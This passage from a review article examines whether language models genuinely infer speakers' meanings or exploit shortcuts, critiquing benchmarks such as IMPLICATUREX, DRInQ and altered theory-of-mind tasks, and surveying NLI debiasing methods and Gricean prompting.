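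There is more reason to suspect that models recognised the sitcom jokes. Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes but kept the dialogue, and the right answer is always the punchline from the script, so a model that had read the scripts could recognise it. Gemini's lead over people was also largest on the jokes, at 12 points in English and 18 in Chinese. But there were only 20 jokes in each language, so the lead amounts to between two and four jokes. Gemini may also just be good at spotting punchlines.

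Even if a model had never seen the test items, matching people's choices would not show that it reaches them as people do. Hu and colleagues leave two explanations open. Models may lack anything like theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, and rely on regularities of language. Or they may have acquired a rough version of it, because some representation of people's beliefs and desires makes text about them easier to predict. People could also rely on regularities of language for some of their choices, in which case a model could use such cues and still process language similarly to people.

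Two later results show the limits of judging a model by how well it fits people's answers. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke built models that explain an utterance by assuming that the speaker follows certain principles, and compared them with people's answers to multiple-choice questions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying language model, a version based on Grice's maxims fitted those answers about as well as a version with no such assumptions. In the guessing game of *On the Same Wavelength?*, the best models' average guesses correlated with people's at above 0.9, but people's individual guesses were more spread out, a difference that a score based on the single best answer would miss.

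The evidence is still stronger than an accuracy score alone. The best models avoid distractors designed to attract shallow matching, lose accuracy where people do when the story is removed, and handle adapted items. No single cue described so far would produce all three results. A large stock of specific associations might, since a model trained on thousands of scenes in which someone declines an invitation by mentioning work would have little need to infer Juan's reasons.

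Researchers would need unpublished items to separate the two explanations, including some on which the literal reading is correct. They would also need to change what the speaker knows or wants while keeping the utterance and the options the same. If Nate's wife has already taken the garbage out and is looking for her keys, "Are you going out?" is probably just a question, but a model that has learnt to connect the words with a request will still choose the request. *DRInQ* (2026) varies the context in a controlled way, and people averaged 89% on it while most of the models tested scored around 60%. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* tests whether models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, give up an implicature once the speaker cancels it.

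## Keeping the utterance and changing the context

If a question means three different things in three situations, a model that responds only to its wording can interpret it correctly in at most one. Tests that keep the utterance and change the context are therefore the most direct check on pragmatic inference. A model can't score well on them by using cues in the utterance alone, although the new context may contain cues that allow other shortcuts.

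### Taking an implicature back

One way to change the context is to let the speaker say more. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues) introduces IMPLICATUREX, a set of 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up remark that cancels it. In one example, Bo offers to help and Aya answers, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." This suggests that Cai needs Bo to buy the drinks. Aya can then cancel this implicature by adding, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now."

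| Where the implicatures come from | Items |
|---|---|
| "Some" in recorded telephone calls (from Degen's collection) | 46 |
| Wall Street Journal articles | 31 |
| Short written exchanges, mostly from earlier test sets | 144 |
| Other remarks in recorded telephone calls | 50 |

The model reads the conversation and a proposed belief, such as "Cai needs Bo to buy drinks", and answers "True" or "False". The team measures how probable each answer is. If b is the belief, c the context, u the utterance and x the cancelling remark, the model passes

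- recognition if P(b | c, u) > P(not b | c, u)
- cancellation if P(b | c, u, x) < P(b | c, u)
- belief update if it passes both.

The cancellation test counts any drop as a cancellation, even one from 99% to 98%. This criterion fits the idea that a speaker can weaken an implicature without denying it, but it is lenient. Qwen 3 0.6B, a tiny model that never accepted any belief, still passed the test on 46% to 74% of the items, depending on their source.

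The team compared the models with 90 people, who rated how likely each belief was on a scale from 1 to 7. A belief counted as recognised if its average rating was above the participants' usual rating. Since half of the test items included a cancellation, that usual rating was probably fairly low. The participants also practised on six examples and had to try again if their rating went in the wrong direction, whereas the models had no examples. The comparison therefore somewhat favours people.

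### Beliefs that are plausible anyway

As a control, the team removed the conversation and asked the models only whether the belief was true. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B accepted the belief in all 46 "some" items. Llama did slightly worse with the utterance included, accepting 44 of 46.

The content of the beliefs explains this result. One belief is that some, but not all, places "nail them for tax", which is a safe guess about places in general. The control resembles the hypothesis-only baselines for NLI, but nobody had trained these models on similar items, so their answers must reflect the models' estimates of plausibility rather than the writing habits of crowdworkers.

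People did not take this test, and the row for people in the published results repeats their scores from the full test. They would probably have accepted many of the same beliefs, so it is unclear whether the models' perfect scores are unusual.

The perfect scores also don't prove that the models used a shortcut on the full test. Suppose that "not all" has a probability of 0.9 before anyone speaks. In the Rational Speech Act model, with α at 1 and no utterance costs, a listener who hears "some" and considers what else the speaker could have said raises this to 0.99. A listener who ignores the speaker stays at 0.9. Both answer "True", so the item cannot distinguish them. Measuring how far the utterance raises the probability would be more useful, but the study reports only whether the probability ended up above one half.

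The control is more informative for the other items. With thinking turned on, GPT-5.4 accepted 44% of the beliefs from the written exchanges without the conversation and 81% with it. Its scores for the 50 other telephone remarks were 20% and 44%, so it clearly used the conversations in both cases. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 88% of the beliefs from the written exchanges without the conversation and only 77% with it, so its recognition score is little evidence of pragmatic inference.

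### Forming a belief and revising it

The telephone remarks without "some" were the hardest items for both models and people:

| | Accepts the belief without the conversation | Recognition | Belief update | Keeps its verdict after an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 78% | 72% | not tested |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking | 42% | 42% | 40% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 20% | 44% | 34% | 96% |
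| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 60% | 36% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92% | 70% | 54% | 86% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The best belief-update score among the largest and newest models of each family was 40%. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, scored 54%, but it also accepted nearly all the beliefs even when given no conversation, which makes recognition easy.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them. Their main example is GPT-5.4, which kept its verdict after an irrelevant remark 96% of the time but correctly revised its belief only 32% of the time (34% in the detailed results).

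But these two figures are not comparable. A model that continues to answer "False" counts as keeping its verdict, which is how Qwen 3 0.6B scored 100% without ever accepting a belief. To pass the belief-update test, a model must first accept the belief. GPT-5.4 did so for only 22 of the 50 items, so it could not have scored above 44%, however well it handled cancellations.

After the cancelling remark, GPT-5.4 became less confident in 17 of those 22 beliefs (77%), Qwen 3 32B in 20 of 21, and people in 36 of 39. The models' main difficulty on this material was therefore drawing the implicature in the first place. Some of the implicatures are also rather loose. For example, "We're close to the golf course" is supposed to suggest that the speaker's family plays golf near home, and a model that answers "False" may just be cautious.

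The team also measured probabilities differently for the two groups of models. It read them directly for the open models, so even a tiny drop was visible, but estimated them from ten replies for the GPT models. If all ten replies are "False" before the cancelling remark, the estimate is zero and cannot fall. This probably explains why GPT-5.4 showed a drop for only one of the 28 beliefs it had not accepted, while Qwen 3 32B showed one for 22 of 29. Their overall cancellation scores of 36% and 84% are therefore weak evidence of which model understands cancellation better.

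The team also tried remarks that should strengthen the belief. On the newspaper items, these remarks never raised Llama 3.3 70B's probability for the belief, although cancelling remarks lowered it 68% of the time. A model that becomes less certain after almost any added text will pass some cancellation items without understanding them. Comparing the drop after a cancelling remark with the drop after an irrelevant one would show whether this is happening.

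Another control used explicit cancelling remarks, such as "Though, to be clear, I'm not saying that you could help". On the 50 telephone remarks, this raised the cancellation score from 60% to 84% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 36% to 50% for GPT-5.4. The team takes the remaining errors as a sign that models have trouble with negation. That may be part of the explanation, but people did not rate these versions, and the GPT scores have the same measurement problem as before.

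The "some" items are a weaker test of cancellation because a model can pass them using ordinary entailment. "I think they all do that now" contradicts "some, but not all", and a model can detect this without inferring why the speaker first said "some".

### One question in several situations

*DRInQ*, a test set by Arai and Ren, keeps a question fixed and changes who asks it, to whom and in what circumstances. For example, "Have you done your homework?" can convey several things:

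| Context | What the speaker conveys |
|---|---|
| None | I want to know whether you've done your homework |
| A father sternly asks his daughter, who is gaming | Stop playing and do your homework |
| A panicked student asks some classmates | I haven't finished my homework |
| A teaching assistant realises that the posted assignment was the wrong one | I didn't want you to do that homework |

The test set has 300 such questions. GPT-4o wrote most of them, as well as the contexts. For each context, it received a question and an intention, such as scolding or apologising, and described a situation in which the question would serve that intention. Arai and Ren favoured intentions far in meaning from the question's ordinary reading. The model being tested chooses from five readings: the one the context was written to support, the ordinary one and three from other contexts. The wrong options are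 thus sensible readings of the same question, and the options' wording provides few clues to the answer.

Arai and Ren then asked people which reading fitted best and kept the 819 items on which at least four of five annotators agreed. The majority's choice became the correct answer, even if GPT-4o had generated the item with a different answer. The literal reading is therefore sometimes correct, unlike in the multiple-choice tests by Hu and colleagues.

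The main comparison used 400 hard items. OpenAI's o3 did best with 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65% and GPT-5 with 62%, while people averaged 88%. All of these models are now old. In the paper's introduction, GPT-4o is the best model with 76%, but the results table lists it at 62%. The table is more detailed, since it averages three runs for each of 12 models. But its 62% is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 82% on the full set, which would require GPT-4o to get practically all of the other 419 items right.

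The selection makes the gap between models and people look larger than it would on ordinary items. Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly because people disagreed with models about them, so models were likely to score low. They also required four of five annotators to agree on every item. If the human average comes from those same annotators, it could not have been below 80%.

On the hard items, people chose GPT-4o's intended reading only 27% of the time, compared with 94% on the rest. Even if o3 got all of that 27% right, the other 40 points of its score must come from items where people rejected GPT-4o's reading, so o3 matched people's choices on at least 55% of those items.

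### Treating every detail as a clue

When the models were wrong, they often gave too much weight to one detail. In one item, an older sibling "confidently" asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, for the volume to be turned down. People chose "Please lower the volume", while a model chose an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

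Over-interpretation can itself be a shortcut. A model could treat every detail in the context as a sign of a hidden meaning, which should work well on most test items because their writers seldom include details for no reason. GPT-4o presumably made the parent sheepish to suggest an apology. A model that uses this cue has made a reasonable inference about the item's writer, but the question is about the parent.

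These errors are the opposite of the literal bias that other studies found in chat models. The difference may come largely from the test items. The tests that revealed a literal bias always included the literal reading as a wrong answer. On many of the hard DRInQ items, people rejected an elaborate reading, so the elaborate reading is the most tempting mistake. Arai and Ren give examples of over-interpretation but do not count them, so its frequency is unknown.

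Most models tested on IMPLICATUREX kept their verdict after an irrelevant remark such as "Thankfully, I submitted before my laptop broke", which is evidence against the simplest form of this shortcut, treating everything as a clue. But that remark is unrelated to the conversation, whereas a sheepish expression at least concerns the speaker. A stricter test would add details about the speaker that people notice but consider unimportant.

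Arai and Ren tried to prevent over-interpretation with four additions to the prompt. One was an instruction not to infer anything from a detail unless it was clearly relevant to asking the question, and another was an instruction not to assume bad intentions without evidence. Under the third, the model had to interpret the question without the context, then consider how the context changed the meaning, and only then choose. The fourth combined the other three.

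On the full set, the additions raised GPT-5 Nano from 41% to 73% and GPT-5 Mini from 71% to 81%, but the larger models hardly changed. The step-by-step instructions helped most. If over-interpretation had been the small models' main problem, the warning about details would probably have helped at least as much.

GPT-5 Nano's starting score on the full set is also odd, because it is slightly lower than the 45% the model scored on the hard items with a similar prompt. The model may have partly struggled to understand the task or produce the required answer format. The published results for these prompts cover only the full set, so they don't show whether any of the prompts reduced over-interpretation on the hard items.

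### Changing what a character knows

Pragmatic inference, such as the step from "some" to "not all", also depends on what people know. A related group of tests keeps the question the same and changes what a character in a story knows. They are based on false-belief tasks, which psychologists use to check whether children understand that someone can believe something untrue. These tasks do not involve implicature, but a model that cannot track what other people know would have difficulty judging whether a speaker knew enough to imply "not all".

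In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) started from stories that GPT-3.5 had solved in an earlier study by Kosinski. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to Sam believing that the bag contains chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was still in the basket.

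Ullman then edited the stories to change the right answer. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave 95% probability to chocolate. It gave 98% to chocolate when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. It gave 99% to the basket when asked where Mark thought the cat was, although Mark had put the cat in the box.

GPT-3.5's answers about the transparent bag were also unstable. When told that Sam is delighted to find the bag and asked what she loves eating, it correctly favoured popcorn. With an extra space before one of the sentences, it favoured chocolate.

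Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplication questions correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learnt to multiply. The analogy holds if the edited stories are easy for people, but Ullman did not test people on them. He also warns that future models may pass because they were trained on published variations, so passing would not be conclusive either.

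In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues expanded these edits into a set of 183 questions. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects, but 0% when the containers were transparent or the object lay on top of them. As with HANS, a score of zero suggests that the model applied a consistent rule, here that people look for things where they left them.

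An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 67% and 71% on the same two edits, but this may not reflect better understanding. A model that often answers with the object's real location will get these edits right and the original stories wrong, and text-davinci-002 did worse than the newer models on the originals.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to assume every detail matters, including a label the character cannot read. This is the same kind of over-interpretation as in DRInQ. They also note that people rarely write down what is obvious, so stories in which someone simply believes the truth may be uncommon in training data.

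Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which GPT-4 goes wrong. In their stories, a woman finds a transparent container of ice cream with the label "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. They added one piece of information at a time:

| What the story adds | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
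| Nothing beyond "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what it says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises its contents. The results show that it was not just repeating the label. However, adding "recognises what is inside" almost gives the answer away. It is also the sort of detail an author includes to show that the contents matter, so adding it would also help a model that gives extra weight to whatever the author mentions.

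### Retests with reasoning models

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses a newly written story for each edit because Ullman's stories are public. The last column of the table averages the scores of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model with thinking turned on.

| Edit | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong answer | Average score in the retest |
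|---|---|---|
| Transparent container with a false label | 95% | 94% |
| The character cannot read | 98% | 81% |
| A trusted friend says what is inside | 97% | 94% |
| The character wrote the false label | 87% | 88% |
| Object moved between transparent containers | 94% | 13% |
| Object moved from on top of one container to on top of another | 97% | 0% |
| A phone call tells the character about the move | 97% | 100% |

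The reasoning models solved most of the edits that GPT-3.5 had failed. With thinking turned off, the Claude model did worse on several of them. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly makes models more reliable at tasks they can already do. With only one new story and at most two questions per edit, the exact percentages mean little.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that the two remaining failures occur because the edits are trivial only for someone who can picture the scene. But transparency alone can't be the obstacle, since the same models did well with a see-through shoe box. The shoe box story includes a statement that you can see what is inside, while readers of the story about moved objects have to infer this.

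The failures may also come from how the stories are written. In the new "on top" story, Adu comes back into the room and "doesn't know what happened" while he was away. Unlike the character in Ullman's version, he is not described as looking around the room. A person might also answer that Adu will look for the flower where he left it, and de Haan and colleagues did not test people. GPT-3.5's failure on Ullman's version is therefore better evidence than the zeros in the retest. Still, Claude called the new story a "classic false belief task" in its written reasoning, so it may have been following a familiar pattern.

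Stories in which the character's belief is true provide a clearer test. De Haan and colleagues also report earlier results from ParaphrasedToMi, a larger set of reworded stories about moved objects:

| Model | Character's belief is false | Character's belief is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
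| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% | 68.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs but much worse on true ones, so its average stayed the same. It seems to have increasingly answered as if the character were mistaken. A test with only false beliefs would have shown a 37-point improvement. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, improved from 37% to 49% on true beliefs with more effort, while its score on false beliefs stayed above 95%.

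## Removing shortcuts from the training data or the training objective

Trying to train a shortcut out of a model also produces trade-offs like o3-mini's between false and true beliefs. Researchers therefore usually report one score on hard items, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and another on the ordinary test set, where it often helps. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used NLI classifiers far smaller than today's chat models.

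### Dropping the easy items

The simplest remedy is to delete training pairs whose wording reveals the label. Liu and colleagues listed phrases that mostly occur with one label and removed every SNLI training pair whose hypothesis contained one. They then balanced the labels and trained ESIM, an older network, on the remaining pairs. Because a smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself, they also trained ESIM on random subsets of the same size for comparison.

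| Training pairs kept | Full SNLI test | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87.6% | 68.2% |
| 67%, chosen at random | 86.9% | 67.9% |
| 67%, without the strongest telltale phrases | 86.2% | 70.9% |
| 4%, chosen at random | 76.8% | 48.9% |
| 4%, without even weakly telltale phrases | 65.3% | 53.8% |

The mild filter raised the score on the hard items by 2.7 points but lowered the score on the full test by 1.4. The strict filter left so little data that both scores were far worse than with no filter. The mild filter's gain may not carry over well to other tests, because the hard items are defined by the same sort of phrases that the filter removes. On MNLI, ESIM's best result was a gain of 0.8 points on hard items with a loss of 3.5 points overall.

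Filtering can also create new cues. If researchers delete the contradictions that contain "no", the word remains mainly in entailed and neutral hypotheses and starts to predict those labels. Gururangan and colleagues raised this concern. Liu and colleagues reply that they mostly remove longer phrases, such as "There are no", rather than single words. This should help, but they argue the point without measuring it.

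Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, kept all the pairs and changed how much each one counts:

weight = 1 / P(label | hypothesis)

A pair gets a weight of about 1.1 if the hypothesis alone makes its label 90% likely, and a weight of 20 if it makes the label only 5% likely. Small errors in the estimated probabilities would greatly change the largest weights, so the team smoothed them. At the best setting for hard SNLI items, accuracy on those items rose from 73.8% to 76.0%, while overall SNLI accuracy fell from 87.0% to 83.6%. The method looks more useful on JOCI, where MNLI's cues are misleading. The accuracy of a model trained on MNLI rose from 41.2% to 48.8% on JOCI, although it fell by almost five points on MNLI itself.

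### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training leaves the data alone and tries to remove the cue from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis. An encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses both lists to choose a label. A second classifier, the adversary, sees only the hypothesis's numbers and learns to predict the label from them. The training then adjusts the encoder to help the main classifier and hinder the adversary. With n adversaries, the encoder minimises

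(1 − λ) × main error − λ × average error of the n adversaries,

where λ sets how much the second aim counts.

In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) tried to remove this bias with one adversary. Accuracy on SNLI fell only slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%, and the adversary did badly, as intended. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on the hypothesis representations, it did nearly as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. The encoder had learnt to make that particular adversary fail, but its representations still contained the cues.

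Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) used 20 adversaries at once in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A fresh classifier could then recover the label from the hypothesis 53% of the time, compared with 62% after training with one adversary and 66% with none. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on hard SNLI items and by 0.8 on the full test, with no trade-off between the two. However, all of those classifiers were linear, so they could only add up weighted inputs. In a version with ten linear adversaries, a more flexible classifier still recovered the label 66% of the time.

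The team also reports an average gain of 2.5 points over 13 test sets. Most of it comes from SPR (13.5 points) and FN+ (12.2 points), and the average gain on the other 11 is 0.6 points. Even then, the model scored about 44% on SPR and 51% on FN+, below the majority baselines that Poliak and colleagues reported for the two datasets.

A smaller accuracy gap between easy and hard items can be misleading too. The strongest adversarial method that Liu and colleagues tried cut the gap on SNLI from 38 points to 11. Accuracy on hard items rose from 58.9% to 67.3%, but more than two thirds of the reduction in the gap came from a fall in accuracy on easy items, from 97.2% to 78.2%.

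### Training beside a shallow model

In the product-of-experts method, researchers first train a deliberately shallow model that can only use the suspected cue. They then train the main model together with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label:

combined(label) ∝ main(label) × shallow(label)

During training, the researchers compute the error of the two models' combined answer but adjust only the main model to reduce it. They then use the main model without the shallow one.

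Suppose that in ten training pairs the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Eight are entailments, one is neutral and one is a contradiction. The shallow model has learnt these proportions and gives entailment a probability of 0.8. The main model is still undecided and gives each label 1/3. In standard training, a pair raises the model's score for entailment by an amount proportional to 1 − P(entailment) if entailment is the right label, and lowers it in proportion to P(entailment) if it is not. If the main model trains alone, the net push towards entailment is

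8 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 ≈ 4.7.

Beside the shallow model, the combined probability of entailment is already 0.8, and the push is

8 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.

Learning that overlap suggests entailment does not reduce the main model's error. To reduce it, the model must learn something that separates the eight pairs from the other two.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, gave their shallow model five measures of how closely the words of the two sentences match. BERT's score on HANS rose from 62.4% to 67.9%, and its MNLI score fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. A simpler method, which gives pairs less weight the better the shallow model does on them, reached 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MNLI. The difference between the two methods may be due to chance, since HANS scores vary widely between training runs. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trained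 both models at the same time and gained 4.4 points on HANS, or 7.4 with a related method. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because it chose its settings on HANS, which had no separate development set.

Multiplying the two models' probabilities is justified only if the cue and the rest of the item are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues tested a case where they were not. They put a code at the start of each MNLI hypothesis that usually matched the label, and a marker at the end that showed when the code was random. When the code was random, an unbiased model would give the label suggested by the code a probability of about 33%. The main model gave it 22.5%, because it had learnt to offset the shallow model's expected mistake and kept doing so after the shallow model was removed.

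### When nobody has named the shortcut

A shallow model helps less if it is built for the wrong cue. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) compared several shallow models and found that a hypothesis-only model improved HANS results less than one designed around word overlap. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) reports that BERT was already fairly robust to hypothesis-only cues, scoring only about four points below the estimated upper limit, but was more vulnerable to word overlap, the less well-known cue.

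Accuracy on an ordinary test set reveals little about how much a model relies on a shortcut. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) trained models on versions of MNLI with an artificial cue. As the share of biased training examples rose from 60% to 90%, accuracy on items where the cue was wrong fell from 78.5% to 61.7%, while accuracy on the original test items stayed at about 84%.

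*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) uses a weak general model as the shallow partner, assuming it will mostly pick up shortcuts, so the cue doesn't have to be named. This worked on HANS, with a small loss on ordinary items. It worked less well on a reading comprehension test, perhaps because the weak model had also learnt useful patterns and the main model therefore got less training on them.

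*Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reports one of the larger gains without labelled biases:

| HANS items for each rule | Rule wrong, before | Rule wrong, after | Rule right, before | Rule right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 52.4% | 83.7% | 99.5% | 88.4% |
| Subsequence | 10.0% | 26.4% | 99.2% | 96.6% |
| Constituent | 17.8% | 45.2% | 99.4% | 95.5% |

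The model improved, but for two of the three rules it still scored below chance on examples where the rule gave the wrong answer.

### Adding counterexamples

Researchers who know the shortcut can also add training items that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates, excluding the test items, and added them to the MNLI training set, making it about 8% larger. BERT then scored close to 100% on HANS, and its MNLI score went from 84.1% to 84.4%. The same additions lowered the MNLI scores of two weaker networks, one from 72.4% to 66.0% and the other from 67.0% to 63.9%.

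A perfect score on familiar templates could come from memorising them. The team therefore repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 kinds of pair and testing on those. BERT's results were very uneven:

| Kind of pair left out | Does it follow? | Correct, MNLI only | Correct, with the other HANS-like pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | no | 0% | 100% |
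| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | no | 22% | 98% |
| The president remembered that the actors performed → The actors performed | yes | 99% | 43% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors → The banker ran | yes | 100% | 3% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | yes | 100% | 0% |

What BERT had learnt carried over to subject-object swaps, but in other cases BERT seems to have replaced one crude rule with another. For the last row, McCoy and colleagues point out that the remaining training data contained many passive sentences whose hypotheses did not follow, so BERT may have learnt to reject every passive. The row about the president matters most for pragmatics. "Remembered" presupposes that the actors performed. BERT nearly always accepted such presuppositions before the extra training,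 but rejected more than half afterwards.

The team also tested comparisons separately, such as whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" entails the same sentence with the animals swapped. On short pairs where the hypothesis did not follow, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73%. On long pairs it rose only from 26% to 33%, possibly because most HANS sentences are short.

### Marking scrambled sentences as invalid

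A classifier that relies on word overlap can ignore word order. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) made order matter by adding a fourth label, "invalid". They cut training sentences into chunks of one, two or three words, shuffled the chunks and gave the results this label. Scrambled items made up half of the training set.

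After this training, BERT recognised at least 94% of MNLI items with a shuffled premise or hypothesis, and wrongly rejected only about 1% of normal ones. It also did better on HANS, which contains no scrambled sentences. Accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1% on items where the subsequence rule gives the wrong answer, and from 2.7% to 11.5% on items where the constituent rule does, but both are still well below chance. The training rewarded only recognising jumbled sentences, which is much easier than working out who did what to whom in a fluent one.

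The method also had trouble with SWAG, a dataset in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a scene. Shuffling the opening sentence had little effect on the trained model. A model can answer 60% of SWAG's items without that sentence, so training did little to make the model use it carefully.

### How far a dataset can be balanced

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that no amount of filtering or adding examples will solve the problem completely. In their toy set of four film reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the data meet the standard that Gardner and colleagues proposed. But a model can still memorise the four phrases, and will then misread "not very good" as praise because it contains "very good".

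One could also balance pairs of words. "Not good" would then have to be positive as often as negative, and a model could no longer learn anything about negation from these reviews. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing could remove the shortcuts and keep the useful information. They accept that partial balancing often improves models.

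They also doubt that complete balance would be desirable. People rarely state all the context a listener needs, so listeners rely on "fallback meanings". The question "Who is the president of the United States?" normally refers to the current president, unless the conversation is about 2019 or a television series. A model that had unlearnt every such default could not interpret questions like this when it had little context.

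One of their alternatives is to stop fine-tuning on large datasets and to prompt a general model with few or no examples, which is how most people now use chat models. This avoids crowdworkers' writing habits, but as Schwartz and Stanovsky note, models can also learn shortcuts during pretraining, such as the reliance on remembered facts that McKenna and colleagues found. Rewarding correct answers did not prevent shortcuts in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* either, which makes sense because a shortcut that gives the right answer is rewarded too.

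Counterexamples should be the easiest remedy to carry over to reinforcement learning, since a developer can include tasks on which the shortcut earns no reward. The product of experts is harder to carry over because it multiplies probabilities over a fixed set of labels, while a chat model writes free text. McCoy and colleagues found uneven transfer in BERT, which is a reason to vary the counterexample tasks widely, although a large model may generalise better from them.

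### Why wording is harder to discard in pragmatics

A model loses nothing useful by unlearning that "cat" goes with contradiction. But "some of" is a useful cue, because speakers choose those words partly to convey "not all", and it remains legitimate unless the context makes it irrelevant. Suppose that listeners infer "not all" from 800 of 1,000 remarks containing "some of". A researcher could balance the data by keeping all 200 exceptions and only 200 of the other 800 remarks. A model trained on the result would learn that "some of" is uninformative. For a remark with no helpful context, it would estimate a 50% chance of "not all", when the real figure is 80%.

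The other remedies have similar effects. In a product of experts, a shallow model would supply the usual reading of "some of" during training, and that reading would be lost when the shallow model was removed. A hypothesis-only filter would delete items such as "Alex did not eat all of the cookies", which is plausible without any premise, and would leave mainly implicatures with surprising content. The independence assumption also fails here, because the cue and the context are related even when the label is fixed. For example, "In fact, Alex ate all of them" is natural after "some" but odd after "all". Clark and colleagues' main model over-corrected under such conditions.

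It seems safer to keep ordinary uses in roughly their natural proportions and add cases in which the context overrides the wording. Schwartz and Stanovsky similarly call for training data with more negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor. The added cases need as much care as the original ones, since models apparently learned another false pattern from CONFER's "again" sentences. Where people disagree about whether a speaker meant "not all", the share who draw that inference is a better label than a single right answer.

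## Teaching models to reason about what a speaker meant

Training examples in which the context overrides the wording can show a model that its usual answer is wrong, but not how to find the right one. Several groups have therefore tried to teach the reasoning itself, first by describing it in the prompt and later through training. Most of these methods raise test scores, but it is less clear whether the models have learnt to reason about what the speaker meant or only what right answers on such tests look like.

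### Grice's steps in the prompt

Kim, Taylor and Kang (2023), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, put worked examples of Grice's reasoning into the prompt. In one, Esther asks whether Juan is going to Paul's party, and Juan answers that he has to work late. The example spells out the inference:

1. Taken literally, the reply doesn't answer the question and seems irrelevant.
2. Esther has no reason to think that Juan has stopped cooperating.
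3. Juan must therefore expect Esther to work out the answer from background knowledge.
4. The relevant knowledge is that work usually takes precedence over parties.
5. So Juan means no.

The team tested text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, on two sets of yes-or-no exchanges:

| Prompt | 492 exchanges from BIG-bench, a large public test collection | 600 exchanges from Ruis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
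| Question only | 68% | 63% |
| Two examples with answers | 77% | 71% |
| Two examples with Grice's reasoning | 91% | 87% |

The last score is slightly above the human average of 86.2%. The model also often supplied sensible background knowledge. When Juan answered "Can he walk now?" with "He is as strong as an ox", the model wrote that such strength implies being able to walk.

Part of the gain can be explained by the model no longer favouring one answer. Its precision and recall with the question-only prompt fit a model that got about 95% of one kind of answer right and only a third of the other, so it must have leaned heavily towards either "yes" or "no". With the reasoning examples, its errors were evenly balanced. The study also didn't test a prompt with equally detailed reasoning that left out Grice's ideas.

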